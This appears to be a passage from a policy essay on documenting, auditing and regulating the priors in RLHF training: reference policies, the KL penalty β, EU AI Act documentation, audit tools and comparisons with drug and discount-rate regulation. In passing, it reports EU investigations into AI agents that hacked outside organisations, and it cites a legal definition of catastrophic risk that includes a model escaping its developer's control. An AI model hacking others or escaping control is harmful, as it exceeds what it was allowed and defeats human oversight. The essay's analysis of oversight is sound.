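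The word "intentionally" matters here. If a reward model has inherited a preference for "Freedom" or "Love" from its base model, nobody encoded it on purpose. The same may be true of whatever part of a chatbot's political leaning comes from its base model, although Santurkar and colleagues' finding suggests that preference training can also shift a model's views. A developer could leave an inherited leaning alone and argue that it has complied with this part of the rule. Trying to remove the leaning means deciding what a neutral model would say, and a critic could call that an intentional political judgment.

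A government that requires neutrality has to define it, and the definition is likely to be political. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's warning against "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Many Americans consider these ordinary goals of fair treatment, and many others agree with the president. Vought's version of the principle leaves out the example. A later administration could keep the same wording and name a different dogma.

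The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their models complied. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped that qualification and required contractors to ensure compliance. The new draft no longer named DEI, but it listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including the selection of training data and fine-tuning. That list came closer than the memorandum to regulating the choices behind a prior.

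A group of technology companies that included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the principles, among other things, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The clause that the agency issued that autumn is milder. It drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models respond factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may stop using the model at any time.

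The Defense Department issued guidance on 20 October 2026, a day after the GSA clause formally took effect. According to Harper, it still refers to the Unbiased AI Principles, makes compliance mandatory, and gives purchasing officers model language to adapt to each contract. A developer that sells to both the Defense Department and the GSA could therefore face two different standards of neutrality from one government.

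These rules cover only government purchases, and a customer is entitled to set requirements for what it buys. They could affect other users if developers find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. A contract clause would then influence the defaults of a product used around the world, including by people who cannot vote in American elections.

### Judging a reference policy by its answers

Whoever chooses a reference policy has to test it to find out what it is like, because it consists of billions of numbers that even experts can't interpret by reading. Christian and colleagues had to test the models to find the "Love" and "Freedom" leanings. Training in machine learning helps a person design such tests and understand why the results differ, but it gives no special insight into which result is better.

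Questions about penalty strength can be put in ordinary language. A developer could ask people how large a majority should be before it changes the model's usual answer, and whether that threshold should be higher for medical advice than for poems. People who have served on a jury or voted in a referendum have already faced similar questions, and they could answer these without knowing what a KL divergence is. An engineer would then have to work out which settings came closest to the thresholds they chose.

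The reference policy is harder because it affects how often a model gives each answer. Participants in OpenAI's exercise compared four answers to each prompt. That format shows which answer people like best, but it can't show that one model gives answer B 21% of the time and another 70%, because both models sometimes give B. Someone who read 20 replies from each model to the same question would typically count about four Bs from the first and 14 from the second. Reviewing that many replies takes time but no technical knowledge.

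Repeated sampling works only for questions that somebody thinks to ask. On its own, a panel is unlikely to think of many of the unusual situations where the prior matters most. Specialists could search for prompts on which two candidate models differ most, and the panel could then decide which differences matter. This would give the specialists considerable power over the agenda, as OpenAI had when it chose the prompts for its participants.

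A laboratory could test whether judging a model's behaviour is enough. It would train several small models on the same preference data, varying the reference policy and penalty strength, and show a representative panel many unlabelled answers from each. A second panel would see the same answers with a plain explanation of the settings, including what text each reference policy had learned from. If both panels chose the same model, people would apparently lose little by judging the answers alone. A different choice by the second panel would suggest that people also care where a model's defaults come from.

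## Whether developers should document their priors

A panel can take training settings into account only if somebody has written them down. Developers now publish more about how they want their models to behave than about the reference policies and penalty strengths they train with. Written disclosure would be a modest reform, because developers would still make every decision and would only have to record what they chose and why.

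People on both sides of the dispute have reasons to want priors documented. An engineer who inherits a value of β without the scale of the rewards can't reproduce the earlier result or tell whether that value suits a new project. Someone who regards β as a value judgment may care more about Rudner's point that people often make such judgments without noticing. If a team had copied β from old code, documenting it would make them notice that they had no reason of their own for choosing it. Starting the record early also helps, because later teams may be unable to reconstruct the priorities behind a reference policy, as Parker and Winsberg warn about climate models.

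### Reward Reports

Developers already have standard formats for describing models and datasets. A model card, for example, is a short document about a finished model, its intended uses and its test results. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that model cards leave out the designers' reasoning: why they chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, and what evidence would challenge those assumptions. A model card also describes a model at one moment, while developers keep retraining their systems and users change their habits in response. (Lambert later wrote the RLHF textbook.)

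Their alternative, the Reward Report, is a six-section document that designers keep revising. The last column of the table suggests what each section could reveal about the priors in an RLHF run.

| Section | What the designers record | What it could reveal about a prior |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this objective was in use | Who was responsible for the settings |
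| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, and any other measures used for tuning | Which judge the developer relied on to pick β |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests the system touches, and how people can contest its decisions | Whether anyone outside the company had a say |
| Implementation | The reward, the algorithm, the data and any influential tricks | The reference policy, β and the starting weights |
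| Evaluation | Test results, and how the system would behave under other designs | What a different reference policy or β would have produced |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, and a log of changes | When the developer replaced the base model |

Some of the template's questions closely fit a KL penalty, though none mentions one. One is how designers who combine several terms into a single objective decided on the scaling, which for a KL penalty is β. Another is which design elements had a surprisingly strong effect on performance, and the template gives the model's initialisation as an example.

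Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, with help from its developers. Their questions included who could veto the chatbot's public operation and what outputs would make its designers take it offline. They also wrote reports on a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and set up a public collection that others could add to. These examples show that outsiders can complete the template when a developer cooperates, but not that a developer would write a report unprompted or keep it up to date.

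Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) took the same idea to policymakers in a white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. They argued that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so regulators need to consider the design in advance as well as check outputs afterwards. They wanted Reward Reports that third parties could audit and people could challenge in court. Their main recommendation was limited to safety-critical uses. A general chatbot may or may not qualify, since people use the same model to write limericks and to ask about drug doses.

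### A sample entry for the two-answer run

The following illustration uses the earlier example with answers A and B to show what a useful entry would contain. The developer and its figures are invented.

> The reference policy is our instruction-tuned model, which gives B 10% of the time. Its base model gave B 30% of the time, and fine-tuning on contractors' answers lowered that. We chose the tuned model for its clearer prose and did not consider which answer it favored. β is 0.5, with rewards measured in log odds. We chose it over 0.25 and 1 because our judge scored it highest. Seventy percent of our raters preferred B. The trained model gives B 38% of the time, and at this setting B would need support from 75% of raters to appear half the time. The trained model would give B 70% of the time with the base model as the reference, or 77% with the tuned model as the reference and β at 0.25.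 Nobody rated answer C, which the reward model scores the same as A. We will revise this entry if we replace the base model or if B's share changes by ten percentage points.

β means little without the second half of the sentence. If the developer had doubled all the rewards before training, a β of 0.5 would have given B 77% of the time instead of 38%. The figure of 75% support is easier to understand, because a reader with no technical training can see from it how large a majority has to be.

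The most revealing part of an entry is the comparison with choices the developer rejected. The developer picked the tuned model over the base model for its clearer prose, and that choice reduced B from 70% of answers to 38%. An entry that gave only the reason would have been true but would have left out this effect.

A developer could estimate such comparisons without training another model. Following the RLHF formula, the developer would draw many answers from a candidate reference policy, weight each by exp(reward/β), and calculate B's share of the total weight. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers dominate the weights. Real training also only approximates the formula. The developer could check the estimate with a small training run for the settings that mattered most.

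Nobody could write an entry like this for every prompt. A developer would have to choose a few hundred on which people disagree and summarise the results, and its choice of prompts would influence which effects it found. Publishing the prompts would at least let others propose additions.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires some of this documentation from developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different kinds of task. Under *Annex XI*, developers must record their "key design choices" with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what they designed the model to optimise, and the "relevance of the different parameters".

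On a plain reading, a requirement to document a model's assumptions and training objective covers the priors in RLHF, because a prior is an assumption. The objective combines a reward with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, so a developer who wrote only that the model optimises for human preferences would omit the penalty. On Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the reference policy is part of the target.

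The word "parameters" is harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the same annex it means the network's weights, but no developer could explain the relevance of each of several hundred billion weights. If the word here means settings, it includes β.

Other wording gives developers room to leave things out. The documentation has to be appropriate to the model's size and risk, and only "key" choices need a rationale. A developer who regards β as a routine setting could omit it in good faith, so the dispute between the two views might become a legal question about which choices are key. But a choice doesn't have to be ethical to be key. In the original example, changing β alone could make B either a minority answer or almost the only one, so β is important on either view.

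When a highly capable model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole, its developers must also describe in detail, where applicable, their adversarial testing and how they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This is the closest the annex comes to naming RLHF.

### The official form

Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that accompanies the Act. Signatories may record the required information in the Code's *Model Documentation Form*. The table shows the fields where a prior could appear.

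| Field | Suggested length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies (any marketed model that this one modifies) | None given | Regulators, and companies building on the model |
| Design of the model, with rationale and assumptions | 100 words | Regulators only |
| Training process, including key choices, assumptions and what the model optimises for | 400 words | Regulators only |
| How and why the developer made key training choices | 200 words | Regulators only |
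| Methods for addressing biases in the training data | 200 words | Regulators only |

The sample entry above is about 160 words, so it would fit in the field for the reasons behind training choices but leave little room for anything else. A summary for a real model could also use some of the 400 words for the training process.

The form's own example of a training process is much less informative. In roughly 80 words, it describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict text, and then trains on human preferences for ten epochs (passes through the data) "to align the model with human values". It names the optimiser and the loss function used for text prediction, but doesn't mention a reference policy, a penalty or β, or whether the preference training used a reward model. A developer who followed the example closely could describe every row of the earlier table, from 21%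 to 99.8%, in the same words.

The law may require more than the example shows, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could ask for more. But people filling in forms tend to copy the example, so adding a sentence to it about what the preference training penalised, and by how much, would be an easy improvement.

The field for model dependencies also has a gap, because it covers only models already on the market. A laboratory that trains a product from its own unreleased base model can write "N/A". When a company modifies someone else's model and becomes responsible for the result, it only has to document the modification. The developer of the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models could have named Gemma and Llama and described its own training accurately without mentioning that each reward model had inherited a leaning from its base model.

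### Trade secrets and public disclosure

Developers may have good reason not to publish training settings they consider trade secrets, but that isn't a reason not to keep a record of them. The EU rules address much of the concern about secrecy by keeping developers' answers confidential. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, regulators see the restricted fields only after the AI Office makes a request, which must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what they strictly need. They must then protect any trade secrets.

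How much a rival could learn also depends on the item. Slocum and colleagues have already published the usual range for β, so a rival would learn little from one more value within it. Anyone can estimate how often a released model gives answer B by asking it repeatedly. The list of rejected alternatives is more sensitive, because it could save a competitor some failed experiments. A developer could reasonably give the exact settings to regulators and publish only a general description of what kind of model the reference was, why the developer chose it, and how large a majority it takes to change the model's usual answer.

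The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. But companies that build products on a model can ask for additional information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and should normally receive it within 14 days. A company building a medical assistant might argue that it needs to know which of the model's habits came from doctors' ratings and which from the reference policy, though the developer could still invoke trade secrecy.

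Two American states have passed laws requiring public disclosure, but mainly about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and publish some basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to disclose its training objective. A developer that relied on a KL penalty to prevent a catastrophe might mention it in its published framework, but it would not have to include a reference policy that affects a chatbot's ordinary defaults, such as how it gives career advice or writes political essays. EU regulators can ask developers about those defaults,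 but the public has no right to see the answers.

### Settings that keep changing

Some settings, such as β or the reference policy, can change too often during training for developers to document each value. They can instead document the rule for changing the setting, for instance that β rises or falls to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference, and their reason for choosing that distance.

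The Code requires signatories to have complete documentation when the model goes on the market and to update it to reflect relevant changes. It doesn't require a running record of experiments. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. If users complained that a chatbot's advice had changed, an investigator could compare the versions from before and after the change.

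The objection is stronger when a developer retrains a released model every week. Software can log the exact settings, but somebody has to write the explanations. Gilbert and colleagues suggest naming in advance the events that call for a revision, such as a measure passing a safety threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. The sample entry uses two such triggers, a new base model and a ten-point change in B's share. A weekly update that met neither condition would need no new text. Small changes could add up, so the developer should measure the ten points from the last written version, not from the week before.

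### Describing intended behaviour

Under another part of the Code, signatories with systemic-risk models give the AI Office a description of how they intend each model to behave. A model counts as having systemic risk if, among other things, its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Chan (2026), *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, the description consists of the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation starts).

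The Code doesn't define how detailed this description must be. Chan argues that its purpose is to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safety measures match the risks, so it has to include every detail that could significantly affect those risks. For instance, a developer that bans its model from helping people build certain weapons should state whether the model may still give general facts about them. Chan applies the same test to conflicts between principles. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, which Chan calculates could conflict in more than 800 pairs, but developers would have to address only the significant conflicts, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information. That would improve on most of the documents in Chalkidis's survey, which rarely explained which objective should take priority.

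A description of a model's intended behaviour can't replace a record of its training. If a developer states that its model should present a range of views on the question that A and B answer, a model that gives B 38% of the time and one that gives it 77% of the time might both comply. On Chan's interpretation, the developer also needn't mention a leaning toward love or freedom unless it significantly affected a systemic risk.

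Political leanings are a closer case. Chan notes that the system prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chatbot told it to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, which could help reduce the risk of manipulation. The prompt for the version for software developers lacked that instruction. Without it, the model's answers depend more on its training, so a record of the reference policy would be more useful for that version.

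Chan also considers what officials should do if a developer leaves something out. A signatory probably can't claim to have no intentions, because the Code's wording presupposes that it has some. Officials can look for indirect evidence of those intentions, such as tests for sycophancy, which suggest that the developer wanted to avoid it. They could do the same for priors. For example, if a developer's researchers had published comparisons of several reference policies, officials could ask why its documentation named none.

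### Enforcement and the risk of boilerplate

The documentation duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts another year later, The Decoder reported.

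The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they show officials expect developers to have drafted the necessary documentation by now. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security against theft, access for outside evaluators, responses to outside safety recommendations, monitoring after release, and copyright, but did not list training objectives.

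Safety incidents have since taken up much of the Commission's attention. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still gathering information and had sent both companies further questions about the incidents and their changes to safety practices. These priorities are easy to defend, since agents that hack other organisations are a more urgent problem than an unexplained β. But they also mean that the rule on design choices and assumptions has had little visible testing.

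Even complete records are of little use if nobody can interpret them. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to work out what every developer's raw settings mean in practice. This is a good argument for making developers translate the settings into consequences, as the sample entry does. An official can compare a 75% threshold with a 55% one in seconds, and can ask a specialist about the few entries that look odd.

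Developers might also fill the fields with boilerplate. The Act already requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and Euractiv reports that many have provided only sketchy information or none. For priors, a developer could write "We used a KL penalty to keep the model's answers coherent", which would be true of many RLHF runs and from which a regulator would learn almost nothing. Boilerplate is harder to write when the questions require numbers and rejected alternatives. The AI Office could require both for a small set of prompts it chose itself, so that developers couldn't pick only the flattering ones.

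A specific answer can still be false. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. An official could easily verify part of the sample entry by putting the question to the released model a few hundred times and counting how often it gave B. But checking the claim that the base model would have raised B's share to 70% would require access to the base model and the reward model, which only the developer has.

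## Whether outsiders should audit or approve priors

An auditor with access to the base model and the reward model could check most of the figures in the sample entry. Outside scrutiny could be limited to reporting whether the developer's record is true. It could also include sensitivity tests, which involve retraining the model with other priors and reporting what changes. Or developers could be required to get an outside body's approval of a model's priors before releasing it.

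Checking a record requires access and some knowledge of statistics, but no opinion about which values a model should have. A sensitivity test also requires computing power, and somebody has to choose the alternative priors. Approval requires a standard for which priors are acceptable.

### Checking the record

According to the sample entry, the reference policy gives answer B 10% of the time, β is 0.5, 70% of raters prefer B, and the finished model gives B 38% of the time. An auditor can check the 10% and 38% figures by sampling both models. Going from 10% to 38% multiplies the odds of B by about 5.5, and the natural logarithm of 5.5 is about 1.7. The reward model scores B 0.85 higher than A. Under the RLHF formula, β is 0.85 divided by 1.7, or 0.5, which matches the developer's entry. If the developer had used a β of 0.1, the finished model would hardly ever have given A.

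With 400 replies, the margin of error on the 38% is about five percentage points. Training also only approximates the formula, so a moderate mismatch would justify asking for the training logs but wouldn't prove the record false. Counting replies can't show whether the team chose the tuned model for its clearer prose. To check that, an auditor would have to read the experiment records or interview the engineers.

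### Inferring the objective from behaviour

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to infer a model's training objective from the text it writes. The tool needs two versions of the model, from before and after preference training. Both continue the same prompts, and the tool treats the later version's text as preferred. It then searches for reward functions that would explain those preferences.

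Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, the tool keeps a probability distribution over them instead of picking one. It represents each text as a list of numbers, called features, computed by averaging the language model's internal activity. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Bou and colleagues supplied the comparisons in five batches and used the distribution from each batch as the prior for the next.

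They tested the tool on models that they had trained to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the inferred reward scored the later version's text higher in 77% of pairs. On a second task, helpfulness, the figure was 73%. They also used the inferred reward to train a fresh copy of a smaller model, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. This worked only from the second batch onward. When they used a reward inferred from the first batch alone, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic because they have almost no content.

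Bou and colleagues had to choose a prior of their own to audit someone else's. They gave every weight the same bell curve centred on zero, to express the belief that no feature matters more than another. Whether this is neutral depends on the features. If ten of them rise and fall with politeness and only one with accuracy, a prior that treats all eleven alike makes politeness likely to matter more.

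Enough data can correct that prior, because it is a belief about a fact, but data cannot correct the assumptions that the Bradley-Terry formula applies and that the reward is a weighted sum. Bou and colleagues list the second assumption as a limitation. They take the distribution's narrowing with each batch as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking, but a distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer. This could happen to an analyst who watched Maria's late nights with a mistaken idea of how her errors arise.

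The tool also cannot separate the raters' preferences from the developer's choice of β. Suppose an auditor applies it to the sample entry, using the reference policy as the earlier version. In about 84% of the pairs where the two versions give different answers, the later one gives B. The tool would show the objective favouring B by 84 to 16, although the raters favoured it by only 70 to 30. This is because the tool recovers the reward gap divided by β, and a β of 0.5 doubles the gap. A developer whose raters favoured B by 84 to 16, and who set β at 1, would have produced the same pairs.

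The reference policy's own leaning cancels out, so the tool would have inferred the same objective if the developer had used the base model as the reference, even though the finished model would then have given B much more often. An auditor would therefore have to measure the reference policy separately and get either β or the reward model from the developer. Few outsiders have the earlier version of a commercial model, so the method would mainly suit auditors whom developers are required to give access.

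### Comparing a model with its rivals

Outsiders without such access can still compare one company's model with others. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) look for behaviour that reflects one provider's own policies. There is no agreed standard of correct behaviour for such cases, so they measure how much a model's answers differ from those of competing models.

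Eight models received the same questions. One method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, calculates the average distance between the target model's answers and the other models' answers, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. The other method uses a separate language model to rate each answer for signs such as evasiveness and refusal.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked language models 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 clearly stood out from the others when used through DeepSeek's own service, but not when Amazon hosted it. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive subjects in US politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on 50 questions about Meta, but the open version of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not. As a check, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1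 and Anthropic's Claude. The more DeepSeek answers the mixture contained, the more the small model differed from the others.

These results are evidence that priors don't explain everything. If a model behaves differently on two services, the cause is probably something one company added, such as a filter or a system prompt, or a different round of training. A review of only the reference policy and β could miss it.

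The method has the opposite weakness when models share a leaning. If all eight leaned left politically, a ninth chatbot with the same leaning would look normal, and a centrist one might look like the outlier. Most of the eight came from Western companies, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a comparison with Asian models could have given different results. Choosing the comparison models is much like choosing a reference policy. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also say that their method cannot establish whether a provider's policy is legitimate.

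### Fixed answers and free answers

Many audits present a model or its reward model with a prompt and two prewritten answers, then check which answer it prefers. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this can miss what a model does when it writes its own response. A model may ask a clarifying question, refuse, or give a partial answer, and a fixed pair of answers does not show how often it does any of these.

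The unrated answer C is an extreme case. In one version of that example, the trained model gives A 12% of the time, B 28% and C 60%. Auditors who compared only A and B would find that the model gives B more often, in line with people's preference, and would pass it. But most users would get C, which no auditor had looked at.

Razeghi limits the error using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. Razeghi proves that the failure rates in the audit and in use can differ by at most twice this distance, though for a simple failure rate the distance itself is a sufficient limit. If the audit uses A and B equally often, the distance between its answers and the model's own is 0.6. If A and B are harmless and C is harmful, this audit reports no failures while 60% of users get a harmful answer.

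The "Love" and "Freedom" results need the same caution, since they come mostly from scoring a fixed list of words. The Alignment Auditor and the comparison of providers have the advantage of using text that the models wrote freely. But both look at single replies, and Razeghi points out that in a conversation, an early answer affects what the model does later.

### Retraining with other priors

A sensitivity test measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its priors. For the sample entry, someone would train the model on the same human data with each of the two candidate reference policies and several values of β. The table shows the formula's predictions of how often each run would give B.

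| Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model (gives B 10% of the time) | 21% | 38% | 77% |
| Base model (gives B 30% of the time) | 50% | 70% | 93% |

When raters prefer B by 70 to 30, the model could give B anywhere from 21% to 93% of the time, depending on the developer's settings. If the raters had preferred B by 95 to 5, all four runs with β at 0.5 or less would have given B more than 97% of the time. A developer could run the test on several hundred questions and publish the ones with the widest ranges, so that people who care about those questions know which ones to examine.

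This takes much more work than checking a record. The table alone takes six training runs, each repeated with several random seeds. For a frontier model, a developer would probably have to use smaller models or estimate the results by reweighting the reference policy's answers, and neither method is certain to predict the large model's behavior. If the developer builds the reward model from the base model, a new base model also requires a new reward model.

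Someone also has to decide which alternatives to try. A developer that tested only β values of 0.49 and 0.51 would find almost no change. Drug regulators have faced the same problem.

### How drug regulators review priors

In a Bayesian drug trial, researchers combine the trial's results with a prior that summarises earlier evidence. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on such trials, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignored it would risk having its evidence rejected.

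Companies should describe and justify the whole prior in the trial's protocol before the trial begins, listing the evidence they used, the evidence they left out and why, and how they avoided picking only favourable studies. They should raise proposals with the agency early and allow time to reach agreement. They should also simulate what would happen if the results conflicted with the prior, including the case where the drug does nothing. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the central message to be that companies have to justify a Bayesian design and can't assume that the agency will allow it.

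Trials with children show most clearly why such care is needed, because companies often want to use evidence from adults. Suppose 120 of 200 adults (60%) responded to a drug, but 16 of 40 children (40%) did. If each adult counts as much as a child, the estimated response rate for children is 57%. If each adult counts a tenth as much, it is 47%, and if adults don't count at all, it is 40%. The FDA warns that without some discount, the adult data would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever they were. It suggests reporting how many patients the prior is worth, which is 20 if each adult counts a tenth as much as a child.

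The agency also wants companies to repeat the analysis with "a range of alternative reasonable choices" for the prior and to report how the conclusions change. One option is a sceptical prior, which gives very large benefits a low probability from the start. The agency does not require sceptical priors and notes that they have not been standard practice, but it suggests considering them when, for example, several closely related drugs have failed. It does ask companies to take account of any evidence that supports scepticism.

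A company also has to say in advance what would count as success, usually that the probability of a worthwhile benefit exceeds some threshold. The guidance allows the company to set that threshold by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one, which is the kind of value judgment Rudner described in his argument about inductive risk.

According to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, warned that the requirements to specify priors, document them and test alternatives could be too burdensome for companies.

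Language model developers could adopt some of this directly. They could justify the reference policy before the final training run, and an outsider could help choose the alternatives for a sensitivity test. The sample entry reports how large a majority B needs to appear half the time, which is much like reporting how many patients' worth of data a prior represents.

The comparison fails in other ways. Data from enough patients will outweigh a trial's prior, but collecting more votes does not weaken a KL penalty. A trial has one main question, which the company must state in advance, while people can ask a chatbot anything. A statistician can usually repeat a trial's analysis with another prior without treating more patients, but a developer who wants to try another prior has to train another model.

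### A technical number that presidents changed

The discount rate in US regulation is closer to β in one respect, because no experiment can show what the rate should be. When a federal agency compares a rule's costs with its benefits, it gives future benefits less weight than present ones, and the discount rate sets how much less for each year of delay. The White House budget office issues instructions on which rates to use. The table shows the main rates and what a benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth today under each.

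| Year | Annual rate | Value today of $1 million in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10% | $8,500 |
| 1992 | 7% | $34,000 |
| 2003 | 3% and 7% | $228,000 and $34,000 |
| 2023 | 2% | $372,000 |
| 2025 | 3% and 7% again | $228,000 and $34,000 |

The 7% rate was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private investment, and the 3% rate reflected the return on government bonds after inflation. Economists can measure both returns, but whether either should determine how much weight a government gives to people not yet born is an ethical question that economists and philosophers have argued about for decades.

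In April 2023, the Biden administration published a draft that would have lowered the main rate to 1.7%. After public comments and a review by outside experts, the administration settled on 2% that November. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new instructions and restore the 2003 ones.

From 2003, agencies had to report most results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, which is a simple sensitivity test. Suppose a rule costs $100,000 now and brings a benefit of $1 million in 50 years. Its benefit outweighs its cost at 3% but not at 7%, so anyone reading the analysis can see that the verdict depends on the rate, even if the government hasn't settled the ethical argument over which rate to use.

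For language models, the comparison fails mainly because a discount rate is one number in a published formula. A critic who prefers 2% can redo the calculation in a spreadsheet, while a critic of a reference policy would have to find another model, obtain the reward model and the preference data, and pay for the training. Elected officials also have an obvious claim to set the discount rate, because the state uses it to analyze its own rules. Their claim to set the defaults of a private company's chatbot is weaker, especially on political topics.

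### What Illinois's audits will cover

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which will soon require outside audits of AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the act borrows many of its obligations from the laws in California and New York. The audit requirement is the important addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a move from relying on developers' own disclosures to independent verification.

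According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. From 1 January 2028, each must annually hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any failures and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

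The audit covers compliance with the Act, which addresses catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. A version of the bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for that purpose.

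An auditor could therefore examine a training objective only if the framework covered it. If a developer wrote in its framework that a KL penalty stops its model from relearning how to help with weapons, the auditor could check that the developer used the penalty and had evidence that it worked. The auditor would have no reason to ask whether the reference policy favours "Freedom" over "Love", or why β is 0.5 and not 0.25. The Act also doesn't provide for approving priors or for retraining with different ones, and an annual audit doesn't delay a release.

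Illinois's law may still matter for priors because it will create firms with the skills and legal standing to examine how a developer trains its models. The same firms could check a record like the sample entry if a later law or a large customer required it.

### Objections to outside review

Opponents can argue that outsiders should test what a model does and leave its training alone. Users see only the model's answers, and a good behavioural test catches a harmful answer whatever caused it. Such a test can also detect the effects of filters and system prompts, which may explain DeepSeek's behaviour and which a review of priors could miss.

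This is a good argument for putting most of the effort into behavioural tests. But testers can try only a small share of possible questions, and a sensitivity test can show which answers depend most on the developer's settings. Bou and colleagues offer some evidence that it helps to examine more than the answers themselves. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the affected answers. Their tool's uncertainty about the reward scored about 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a toxicity classifier that saw only the answers scored about 0.57. The comparison somewhat favoured their tool, because the classifier is designed to recognise toxic text, not odd keywords.

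Another objection is that requiring approval would freeze research. Developers try many settings, and in some of Ackermann and colleagues' runs the reference policy changed every 200 training steps. Requiring a permit for each change would make such work impractical. An approval scheme could avoid this by covering only models a company is about to release, and by approving a rule for changing the settings instead of every value. The FDA similarly concentrates on the trials companies use to show that a drug is safe and effective.

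Even so, approval would take time. Drug companies plan trials over years, while AI developers often release new models within months of one another. Waiting for approval could also delay a model that fixed a known fault. Audits and sensitivity tests after release would avoid most of this delay. They would come too late for the first users, but a developer can retrain a chatbot whose defaults turn out badly. The case for waiting is much stronger when a mistake could be irreversible.

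Reviewers might also give in to political pressure. The discount rate returned from 2% to 3% and 7% after a change of president, and federal contracts already include a disputed neutrality requirement. An agency that approved reference policies could reject those whose answers on immigration it disliked, and so influence what every user reads.

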